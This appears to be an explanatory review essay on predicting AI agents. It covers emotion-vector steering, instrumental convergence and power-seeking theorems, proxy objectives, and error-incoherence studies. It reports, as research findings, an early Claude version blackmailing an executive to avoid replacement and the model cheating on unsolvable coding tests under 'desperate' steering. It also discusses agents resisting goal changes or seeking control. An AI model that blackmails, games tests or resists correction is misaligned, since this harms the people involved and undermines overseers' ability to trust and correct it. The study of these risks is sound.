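In the ultimatum game, language models make more equal offers than people but also reject fewer unfair ones, according to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), which reviews comparisons between models and people, mostly with older models. A proposer who cared only about money, and expected the same of the responder, would offer the smallest possible amount, but people typically offer 40% to 50%, according to *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026). A model that accepts $2 out of $10 is acting like a responder who cares only about money, or like someone who is not easily offended.

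One experiment in Teo's review found that models with better reasoning came closer to the self-interested solution. Teo argues that models reproduce solutions to famous games from textbooks and research papers rather than working out what is in their interest.

Bin Tareaf's experiment helps separate these explanations. He changed the ultimatum game so that a responder received 40 points for rejecting an offer. A responder who wanted points should then reject anything below 40 and accept anything above it. He gave twelve models a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points. Only one model, the only one trained for reasoning, set its threshold correctly. Two moved their thresholds part of the way towards 40, and two moved them in the wrong direction. Another model rejected low offers only under the new rules, but used the threshold typical of people instead of 40.

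So most of these models were not calculating their own interests, even when they appeared to act on them. But all twelve were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the reasoning model's success suggests that stronger models would do better.

### Frightened models

Tak and colleagues tried to induce emotions in Qwen3-4B either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by steering, which means adding a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity while it runs.

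When the prompt called for even mild fear, the model stopped gambling, however good the odds. Steering it towards fear also made it more cautious, but it was still more willing to gamble when the expected payoff was higher, which is closer to how a frightened person behaves. A prompt for anger made the model accept some gambles that were worth less on average than the certain sum.

The model's written reasoning also differed between the two methods. After a prompt, the model reasoned in a calm tone about what a frightened person would do, then did it. After steering, the reasoning sounded emotional. Both methods made the model's choices slightly less consistent with the axioms. Inducing sadness or disgust also made it reject more unfair offers, as those emotions do in people.

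### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model might also have internal states resembling emotions when nobody has tried to induce them. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and found a pattern of internal activity for each one:

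1. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, on 100 different topics, in which a character felt that emotion.
2. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed each story, leaving out the opening words, where the emotion might not yet be clear.
3. They averaged the activity over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This left what was distinctive about that emotion.
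4. They removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally neutral text.

The result for each emotion is a list of numbers called a vector. The researchers could then measure how active each vector was in new situations. For example, when the painkiller dose a user reported taking rose from safe to dangerous and the rest of the message stayed the same, the "afraid" vector became more active.

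Finding such vectors is not very surprising. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the procedure with a list of numbers for each word, averaged over each story, and also identified the emotions. A story about grief contains words like "funeral" even if it never mentions grief, so much of the evidence could come from vocabulary. But averaged words cannot explain the painkiller result, and they don't test what happens when researchers change a vector's activity.

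Sofroniew and colleagues measured a language model's preferences by asking it to choose between every possible pair of 64 activities. From its choices they calculated ratings with the Elo system, best known from chess, in which players gain points by winning. Being trusted with something important to someone had a rating of 2,465, formatting data into tables had 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people had 583. The model tended to prefer activities that activated vectors for pleasant emotions.

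The researchers then steered the model with a single vector while it read about one half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had been as popular as another would now be chosen over it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, those that had been more active for preferred activities also tended to raise ratings more. This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's stated preferences, but not that the model enjoys anything.

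### Desperation, calm and misconduct

The vectors also affect more serious behavior. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's shorter account of the study, describes a test in which the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. The model reads that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of tests. The released version rarely does this.

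Steering towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering towards "calm" made it less common. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose to 72% when researchers increased "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to 0% when they did the reverse. Reducing the "nervous" vector also led to more blackmail, as though the model had become less inhibited. A moderate increase in "angry" made blackmail more common too, but with a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat.

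Anthropic found a similar pattern in programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and peaked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem. Increasing "desperate" activity made the model cheat more, and increasing "calm" activity made it cheat less. When researchers reduced "calm", the model's reasoning filled with outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", the model sometimes cheated while its reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have had no warning.

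How honestly the same model behaved on the same task depended on a pattern it had learned from stories about emotion. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI system is a pure reasoner that only imitates emotional language.

### Whether these states are emotions

Anthropic calls these states "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behavior that resemble an emotional person's and depend on internal emotion concepts. It does not claim that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise holds that the strongest evidence is for emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

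The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think that even the term "functional emotions" overstates what Claude has. In their view, emotions interpret a situation, for instance as threatening, and also reorganise how an animal deals with it. A frightened animal's attention narrows, its decisions speed up and its body prepares to act, and these changes last until the danger has passed. They accept that Claude does some of the interpreting, but argue that the way it processes information stays the same. An active "afraid" vector influences the next word just as any other feature of the text would.

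Sofroniew and colleagues' findings give this some support. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage, including the emotions of fictional characters, and the researchers found no lasting pattern of activity that corresponds to the assistant's mood. However, the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so it could keep track of an emotion without such a pattern. The experiments also mainly measured the model's output, so they don't establish that its attention never narrows when it is "desperate".

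Goldenberg and Gross also object that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain, whereas each of Claude's has a single vector. This argument is weaker, because they also say that an artificial emotion would not need any particular physical form. It is therefore unclear why it should have to vary as human brain activity does.

Claude has at most some of the components of a human emotion. It has no bodily state, and the evidence on attention is limited, but a rise in its blackmail rate from 22% to 72% looks a lot like a change in readiness to act. This readiness may be the most important component for predicting what the model will do.

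### What models inherit from human writing

Many of these patterns probably come from human writing. Predicting text requires anticipating that a desperate character will do things a calm one would not. Anthropic found that the emotion vectors come from the initial training on text, and that later training only changed how active they were. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, later training made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active. The framing effects Payne found also depended on the story, which would be expected if models had learned them from how people write about sport or careers.

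Learning from human text explains only part of how language models choose. Models that split the money evenly in the dictator game are more generous than people usually are, which may come from training them to be helpful and fair. Comparing models before and after that training would help test this, but most of these experiments did not do so. The newest GPT models have also largely lost the human dislike of risk in simple gambles, although they too learned from human writing.

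Today's language models are therefore not the purely logical agents that people imagine. They make errors of consistency, and some of their choices depend on states modelled on human emotions. These traits come from how people built them. A chess program that learns only by playing against itself never reads about desperate people, so it cannot learn to act like them, and neither could a sand-counter trained entirely by reward. Simon's theory suggests that the sand-counter might still develop something that works like fear if it often had to drop one task to deal with a sudden threat. This fear would be a response to whatever threatened the counting, which might not frighten a person.

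## What can be predicted from knowing an agent's goal

Suppose somebody builds the sand-counter, and we know its only goal is to count the sand on Boracay. If it is capable enough, we can be fairly confident that it will count accurately. It is harder to predict whether it will use sieves, drones or satellite images. It is also hard to predict what will happen to the island's hotels, because the goal doesn't mention them.

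We can try to predict three things about an agent:

- its actions, which are the particular steps it takes
- its results, meaning how far it achieves its goal
- its side effects, meaning everything else that its actions change

Someone can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another, so an agent can be more predictable than people in one respect and less so in another.

### Imagining yourself in someone's place

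People often predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place. To guess how a friend will react to losing her job, you imagine losing yours and then adjust for what you know about her, such as that she hated the work. You don't need a list of her goals. This method also helps you predict the side effects of a request. If you ask a colleague to get you a coffee quickly, you can be confident that he won't shove anyone out of the queue, because he dislikes shoving people as much as you do.

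The method works less well when the two minds differ. Someone who would happily accept a large gift would wrongly expect the Au and Gnau to accept every generous offer in the ultimatum game. Bostrom warns against the same mistake with AI, using an example from Yudkowsky. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, as though a giant insect would find her attractive. Similarly, a person who imagines being bored by counting sand for a thousand years may expect the sand-counter to give up.

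The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described a method that does not require the two minds to be alike. He called it the "intentional stance", and it goes roughly like this:

1. Treat the thing you want to predict as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it should believe, given what it has been able to observe.
3. Work out what it should want, given its needs or its purpose.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those goals according to those beliefs.

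Dennett applied this method to people, animals, chess computers and even thermostats. Someone playing against a chess computer can expect it to capture an undefended queen without understanding its program. Since the method assumes rationality, it should suit a purely logical agent better than it suits people. Someone using it would not expect the inconsistent answers that people give to the disease problem.

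However, the last step requires the predictor to work out the agent's best action. This is easy when there is an undefended queen to capture, but much harder when the agent is a better planner than the predictor.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess shows how predictable results can be even when actions are not. In the Elo system, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. If the stronger player is d points ahead:

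expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating difference | Stronger player's expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A player who is 800 points weaker can therefore be almost certain of losing, but cannot predict the moves that will beat them. If they could reliably predict those moves, they could play equally well themselves and would not be 800 points weaker.

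Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* discusses what can be predicted from an agent's goal, using the example of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion. Yudkowsky's best guess at Kasparov's next move would be the best move Yudkowsky himself could find, and he would make the same guess for a lesser grandmaster. Believing that Kasparov is the stronger player doesn't change which moves Yudkowsky expects, but it does change who he expects to win.

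One reader, in a discussion titled *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, objects that this is nothing special, since anyone can predict that about half of many fair coin tosses will be heads without being able to predict any single toss. Another reader, commenting on *Belief in Intelligence*, gives a good answer using a pinball machine. If you know the odds of every bounce, you can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. But knowing the odds you would give to each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict that he will win. You also have to know that he is trying to win and is good at it. A computer that picked moves at random according to a weak player's guesses about Kasparov would probably play about as badly as the weak player.

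Predicting an outcome from an agent's goal is usually harder than it is in chess. Chess ratings summarise many earlier games under fixed rules, and nobody has a record like that for a new kind of agent in a new situation. The forecast that the stronger player will win also fails if that player has a different goal, such as letting a child win. And we can infer little from it about anything the winner doesn't care about, such as how many pawns will be left. Those details hardly matter in chess, but elsewhere an agent's side effects might be what people care about most.

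### Three ways to predict a superintelligent agent

Bostrom suggests three ways to predict the behavior of an agent that is much more intelligent than people:

- Design: if its designers manage to give it a particular goal that does not change, it will pursue that goal. People who know what the designers want can therefore predict something about the agent before it exists.
- Inheritance: if someone makes the agent by copying a human brain into software, it may keep that person's motives.
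- Convergent instrumental reasons: some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that the agent will probably have them, whatever it ultimately wants.

Predicting an agent's behavior from its design depends on whether the designers gave it the goal they intended, which is difficult if they can't state exactly what they want. If the agent instead inherits its goals by being copied from a person, the prediction depends on the copy being accurate, and Bostrom warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt the person's values. Language models also inherit from humans, but more loosely, by learning from human writing.

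The third method is the most ambitious because it requires the least information. Bostrom compares it to predicting that people will file tax returns. Hardly anyone has a final goal of filing a tax return, but failing to file causes trouble that interferes with most other plans.

Bostrom lists five instrumental goals of this kind, and describes exceptions to them. For the sand-counter, they would look something like this:

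| Instrumental goal | Why the sand-counter might have it | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | It cannot count sand if someone destroys it | An exact copy could continue the count |
| Keeping its final goal | If it later wanted something else, it would stop counting | Others would help it only if it changed its goal |
| Better reasoning and more information | It would make fewer counting errors | It could get reliable advice more cheaply |
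| Better technology | It could count faster | Developing the technology would cost more than it saved |
| More resources | It could build more counting machines | Rivals already controlled the resources |

An agent with a modest goal may still keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the agent would continue if checking had no downside for it and it had nothing better to do. An agent whose goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach could keep recounting them for the same reason.

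Bostrom points out that this does not make an agent's specific actions easy to predict. We might correctly expect a superintelligent agent to want more resources and still have no idea how it will get them, just as we can expect Kasparov to win a chess game without knowing which moves he will make. Its past behavior could also mislead us, because it might cooperate with people as long as that helps it count sand, then stop as soon as it has a better option.

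### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible should go to the shop, because stopping to develop advanced technology would only delay the milk.

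To test Bostrom's claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and calculates what it would probably choose. In a one-off choice between any two options, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is its own destruction. But in some other decisions, Gallow finds that the agent leans towards:

- options that leave less to chance
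- keeping its current desires
- options that allow more choices later

To illustrate the third tendency, suppose there are five prizes, and each day the agent can take that day's prize or wait for the next one. It will take the first prize only if it likes that one best, so if its desires are random, there is an 80% chance it will wait.

An agent with this tendency will not necessarily try to stay alive. In Gallow's counterexample, an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, the agent is more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow notes in an online discussion that plans for gaining power often allow more choices but leave more to chance, so the two tendencies conflict, and it is unclear which would be stronger. In the paper, Gallow concludes that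 Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but is "mostly false".

Even the tendency to keep current desires is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. This seems right about the agent after the change. But the sand-counter still wants to count sand when it decides whether to change its goal, so it would normally refuse, for the same reason as Häggström's paperclip maximiser.

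Gallow's result is strong evidence against the claim that almost any conceivable desires would make an agent seek resources, but weaker evidence about agents that people might build. An agent with random desires about everything might want to play Russian roulette for its own sake. The sand-counter cares only about the count, so extra machines are more clearly useful to it. Whether it would try to get them still depends on what it would have to give up to get them.

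### When more power is better for almost any goal

Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the convergence claim in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, if it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or make them more likely. Tarsney also assumes that we know almost nothing about the agent's goals, and proves two simple results about choices between two positions:

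- If one position offers every possibility that the other does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose it than the other.
- If one position would let the agent do better whatever its goal was, the agent is practically certain to choose it, unless it doesn't care what happens at all.

Real choices are rarely this simple, because gaining some possibilities usually means giving up others. Tarsney proves that when choices involve such trade-offs, no measure of power can predict, for every choice, which option such an agent is more likely to take. For example, suppose an agent can influence which of four candidates gets a job. It can veto one candidate, which gives the other three a 1/3 chance each, or back one candidate, which gives that candidate a 1/2 chance and the others 1/6 each.

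| Agent | Chance of a result it likes with a veto | Chance of a result it likes with backing |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one candidate and is happy with the others | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants one candidate and dislikes the others | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent should choose the veto and the second should back its favorite. We can't tell which position is more powerful, or which one an agent will choose, without knowing something about what the agent wants.

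The main exception is nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent with goals would find such power attractive, unless the agent already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. So the convergence claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do if it has a realistic chance of taking control than if it is surrounded by rivals of similar strength. Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not come at others' expense. If a group of friends are so deferential that any of them could choose the pizza toppings, they all have complete power over the toppings. Conflict is more likely when agents want different things and won't give way.

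### From wanting power to taking it from everyone

Predicting that AI will disempower humanity requires a stronger claim than any of these, namely that an agent would want power enough to disregard everything else it values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not do it even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

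The best-known attempt to support the stronger claim with mathematics is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In one of their examples, an agent can either enter one of two rooms, each with several states to move between, or shut down permanently, which is a single state. If we take any set of rewards and consider all the ways of assigning them to the states, entering a room tends to be the best choice more often than shutting down, because the rooms contain more states.

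Thorstad replies with an example called Dreamland, in which designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. By the same reasoning, most rewards would now lead the agent to enter Dreamland and stay there. That would give designers an easy way to make AI harmless, but it seems more likely that an agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do. Training also does not rearrange an agent's values at random. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her could not easily have ended up with the opposite preference.

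This is a good reply to the theorem, but the bank example is less reassuring about an agent with a narrow objective, because such an agent has no other values to give it a reason not to rob one. The sand-counter would avoid robbing a bank only if the robbery was likely to make its count less accurate.

### A help desk that closes tickets

Even a designer who knows exactly what an agent's objective is can be surprised by what it does. Suppose a company rewards an automated help desk for each customer request, or "ticket", that it closes. The company really wants to solve customers' problems, but closed tickets are easier to count. The system can follow one of three plans each day:

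| Plan | Tickets closed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Write good answers | 10 | 8 |
| Write brief answers | 14 | 7 |
| Close tickets without reading them | 60 | 0 |

A system with a weak search finds only the first two plans and chooses brief answers. The company solves one fewer problem a day but closes 40% more tickets, so the objective looks reasonable. The company then installs a system with a better search, which finds the third plan, closes 60 tickets and solves no problems.

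Both systems have the same objective, and neither makes a mistake in pursuing it. Anyone could have predicted that the better system would close more tickets. The company is surprised by a side effect, which occurs because the reward gave no weight to solving problems. Testing the weaker system would not have revealed the danger, because that system never found the harmful plan.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this kind of problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target. Economists study a similar problem, in which an employer can reward only what it can measure. Human employees exploit bad targets too, but most help desk workers would hesitate to close every ticket unread, because they would feel bad for the customers or worry about losing their jobs. A manager can foresee this hesitation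 by imagining doing the job, and so may not notice how much the target leaves out.

Adding a reward for a useful step can also go wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for an instrumental goal can make an agent keep pursuing that goal and never pursue the final one. Suppose the help desk earns 100 points for solving a problem, which takes an hour, and 2 points for asking a customer a helpful question, which takes a minute. It can earn 120 points an hour by only asking questions, but only 100 by solving problems, plus a few for any questions it needs to ask. So it will keep asking questions and never solve anything.

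Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would misread their designers' wishes so badly. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors to test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and explained that the aim was to save lives. Similarly, a language model asked to "close as many tickets as possible" would probably infer that it should read them first.

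This is a fair reply if the objective is an instruction that a well-trained model interprets. It is less convincing if the objective is the reward used in training, because training reinforces whatever earns the reward, even if the system understands that its designers wanted something else. A model's prediction of its own behavior in an imaginary case is also weak evidence of how it would behave after long training on closed tickets.

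### What happens to things the objective leaves out

The help desk example uses invented numbers, so it cannot show how general the problem is. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about objectives that include only some of the things people care about.

One example is a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of these four, and because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure.

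Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1, and diversity and well-being both start at 7. As the system pursues its objective, it takes resources equally from the two things it ignores:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's objective | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

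At first, the system makes things better, because it improves what was scarce and does little harm by reducing what was plentiful. Past the halfway point, every gain in the objective lowers overall value. In the last step, the objective rises by about 1% and overall value falls by about 12%. Someone who watched only the early stages would conclude that the objective was working well.

The loss in this example is limited because diversity and well-being stop at zero. The theorem concerns cases where the harm can be much greater. Its main assumptions are:

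- People always prefer more of each thing they care about, but the objective leaves at least one of those things out.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one thing means less of another.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can have this effect, because more and more of one thing eventually stops making up for the loss of another.
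- The system keeps improving its objective until it is as close as possible to the maximum, and nobody changes the objective or turns the system off.

Under these assumptions, the system will eventually produce an outcome at least as bad as any we name, provided that something the objective omits can fall far enough. The proof starts with the situation that scores highest on the objective among those better than the named outcome. A higher score is still possible, because reducing something the objective omits frees resources to increase something it includes. But every situation with a higher score is at least as bad as the named outcome, so a system that keeps raising its score must eventually reach one, whatever search method it uses.

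The theorem therefore allows a limited prediction about side effects. If we know which things an objective leaves out and which of them compete with it for resources, we can expect those things to get worse, but we cannot predict how or how soon. The theorem's assumptions are demanding, however. Real systems often stop well short of the maximum, and some things that people care about do not compete with the objective, so pursuing it need not harm them.

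Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. One is to require the system to leave unchanged everything the objective omits. In their model, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is then a real gain, but the designers would need a way to protect things they may not have thought of. The other is to update the objective regularly to cover whatever currently matters most. This can guarantee improvement for a while if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. It also requires a system that lets people change its objective, and an agent that wanted to keep its final goal would have a reason to stop them.

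## How predictable people and AI systems are in practice

Forecasters have had some success predicting what people will choose in simple experiments, but much less predicting how people's lives will turn out. Researchers who study AI systems have asked whether a model that goes wrong does so in the same way each time. If it does, someone who has seen it fail can at least predict how it will fail next.

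### Predicting a person's next choice

In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and transcribed 160 experiments into ordinary text. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that the transcripts contain 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, in tasks involving decisions, memory, learning and planning. They trained the model to predict only the participants' responses, not the rest of the text.

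*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Centaur predicted people's behavior better than both the original Llama model and existing cognitive models, which psychologists design to explain how people think. It also did better on some tasks that were not in its training data, so it had learned regularities that carry over from one task to another. But beating earlier models does not make each prediction reliable. A model that gives a 65% chance to what people go on to choose is better than one that gives 55%, but its predictions will still often be wrong.

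*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts many choices well, but disputes that this makes it a model of how people think. It argues that anyone judging such a system must examine its training data closely. This criticism matters more to psychologists than to forecasters, who only need accurate predictions, but it becomes a problem for forecasters too when circumstances change. A shopkeeper who knows that a customer buys bread every Friday can predict next Friday's purchase, but not what the customer will do if the price doubles.

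People can be predictable without being rational. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, most students took the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other. A forecaster who knew about framing effects and predicted the majority choice in each version would have been right about 75% of the time, compared with at most 53% for one who assumed that students choose consistently and so made the same guess for both. Treating people as purely logical agents can therefore make forecasts worse.

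### Predicting how a life will turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested a much harder kind of prediction. Its organisers gave researchers survey data on American families, collected from a child's birth to the age of nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the study covered more than 4,200 families and drew 160 models, from conventional statistics to machine learning, all of which did poorly.

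The organisers, who published the results in 2020, scored the models using R², where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means doing no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best models reached about 0.2 for several outcomes, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025). That is a small improvement over guessing the average. If guessing gives a typical error of 10 points, a model with an R² of 0.2 has a typical error of about 8.9.

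Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tested whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. They used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen, such as household income, whether the child had taken honors courses, and how many school days a week the child ate breakfast. They had over 15,000 pieces of information about the earlier years and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Some outcomes were much more predictable than others, but most were not very predictable. Even for the most predictable ones, the elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple one.

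These results come from only half of the families, and Cantrell and colleagues plan to check them on the other half. The researchers also used methods that were already standard when they began, so newer methods might do better. But their models did about as well as the best entries in the original challenge, and those had only modestly outperformed a regression with four variables.

Researchers disagree about why the predictions were so poor. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) describes three possible explanations: scientists understand child development less well than they thought, the outcomes are inherently unpredictable, or a few thousand families are too few for machine learning. It also describes a new challenge to predict who will have children in the Netherlands, using government registers as well as surveys. Registers cover far more people, so the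 challenge should help test whether the sample was too small.

Data from more families would not solve every problem, though. The last survey the models could use took place six years before the outcomes, when the children were nine, so it could not record later events such as an accident at thirteen. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), 16 researchers held 114 interviews with 73 people from 40 of the families to separate the error that better data or methods could remove from the error that would remain.

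A purely logical agent could also lose its job because its employer went bankrupt, so none of this suggests that the families behaved irrationally. Because life outcomes depend on other people and on luck, they are a poor test of how predictable someone's choices are.

How predictable something seems also depends on what the forecaster is predicting. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. It normally can't fall, so last year's h-index is a good guess at this year's. *Predictability of Complex Systems* calls this "illusory predictability", because a forecaster can do well without knowing anything about the scientist's future work. The sand-counter's running total would be easy to forecast for much the same reason.

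### Two ways to miss a target

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things on different attempts. Statisticians already have a way to separate the two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a system's average output and the target. Variance measures how much its outputs differ from their own average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it runs from 0, when every mistake is the same, to 1, when the mistakes cancel out on average. Three imaginary systems that should output 0 show how this works:

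| Outputs | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 5, 1, 5, 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |

The systems in the top two rows miss by the same amount. But an observer could predict the next output of the system that always gives 3 and correct it by subtracting 3. If the other system switches between 3 and −3 at random, the observer knows how far it will miss but not in which direction.

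The measure requires a correct answer to compare outputs with. Hägele and colleagues therefore used mostly tasks that have one:

- multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge
- SWE-bench, in which a model fixes problems in real software and automatic tests check the result
- questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected
- a toy problem in which small models imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical bowl

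The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and models of several sizes from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities instead of distances. Some safety questions were open-ended, with no single correct answer, so for these they measured only how much the answers varied. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently on nearly every attempt.

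### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

In every setting, models made less consistent mistakes on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions might cause both long reasoning and scattered guesses, so Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question that were longer than the model's median with those that were shorter. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their mistakes were much less consistent.

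Length may still not be the cause. Critics have pointed out that some answers might need a long argument to look plausible. If so, longer attempts would end in a wider range of answers for any model. Hägele and colleagues also found that giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. So an unusually long attempt may mean that a model is struggling, and telling it to think less would not necessarily help.

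Averaging several attempts made o4-mini more consistent. As expected mathematically, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, and the bias did not change. If the system that outputs 5, 1, 5, 1 at random averaged four independent attempts, its variance would fall from 4 to 1, but its squared bias would still be 9. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting a file.

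### Larger models

Larger models are better at pursuing whatever goal they have, which might make their failures more consistent, but the evidence is mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their mistakes on easy general-knowledge questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, although this trend was noisy. In the toy problem, larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

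Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to seem less coherent to the second. This is weak evidence about AI, because an entity may seem less coherent just because it does more things. A university may seem less coherent than a thermostat for this reason, even if it is quite good at everything it does.

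A rise in error-incoherence also does not mean that a model has become less predictable overall. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, while a larger one has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 1:

| Model | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| Large | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

The larger model makes much smaller errors and varies less from one attempt to the next, so it is easier to predict. Its error-incoherence is higher only because its consistent error fell faster than its inconsistent error.

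### What the study can tell us about goals

Critics of the study have objected that a broken program that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent, while a brilliant system would count as incoherent if its variance was tiny but its bias was even smaller. They also point out that a model that keeps getting a chemistry question wrong does so because it lacks knowledge of chemistry, not because it is pursuing a wrong goal.

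Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher on the study, replied that measured trends in the types of error are a better guide to very capable systems than thought experiments. Having a powerful model with little bias and more variance would be "a much better position to be in", because any bad behavior would be less likely to add up to a consistent plan. The point about consistency seems right, since a thousand copies of a model that each make a different mistake are less likely to take over a company than a thousand copies that all pursue the same goal. But bias on exam questions may be weak evidence of whether the copies would pursue the same goal.

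Hägele and colleagues concede that bias can come not only from a model that fails to learn its training objective, but also from an objective that differs from what the designers wanted. They think their tasks had no serious problem of the second kind, since the correct answer was what everyone wanted. But they worry that if the objective were badly specified, this kind of bias would come to dominate as models became more capable, because better learning would remove only the other errors.

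A help desk that closes every ticket without reading it solves no problems and fails the same way every day, so its error-incoherence is 0. To learn whether real models fail like this, researchers have to study cases in which the rewarded behavior differs from the intended behavior.

### Siding with the grader

Developers train many models by having an automatic grader score their outputs and reinforcing the ones that score well. A model could learn from this to do what its developers want, or it could learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two behaviors look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

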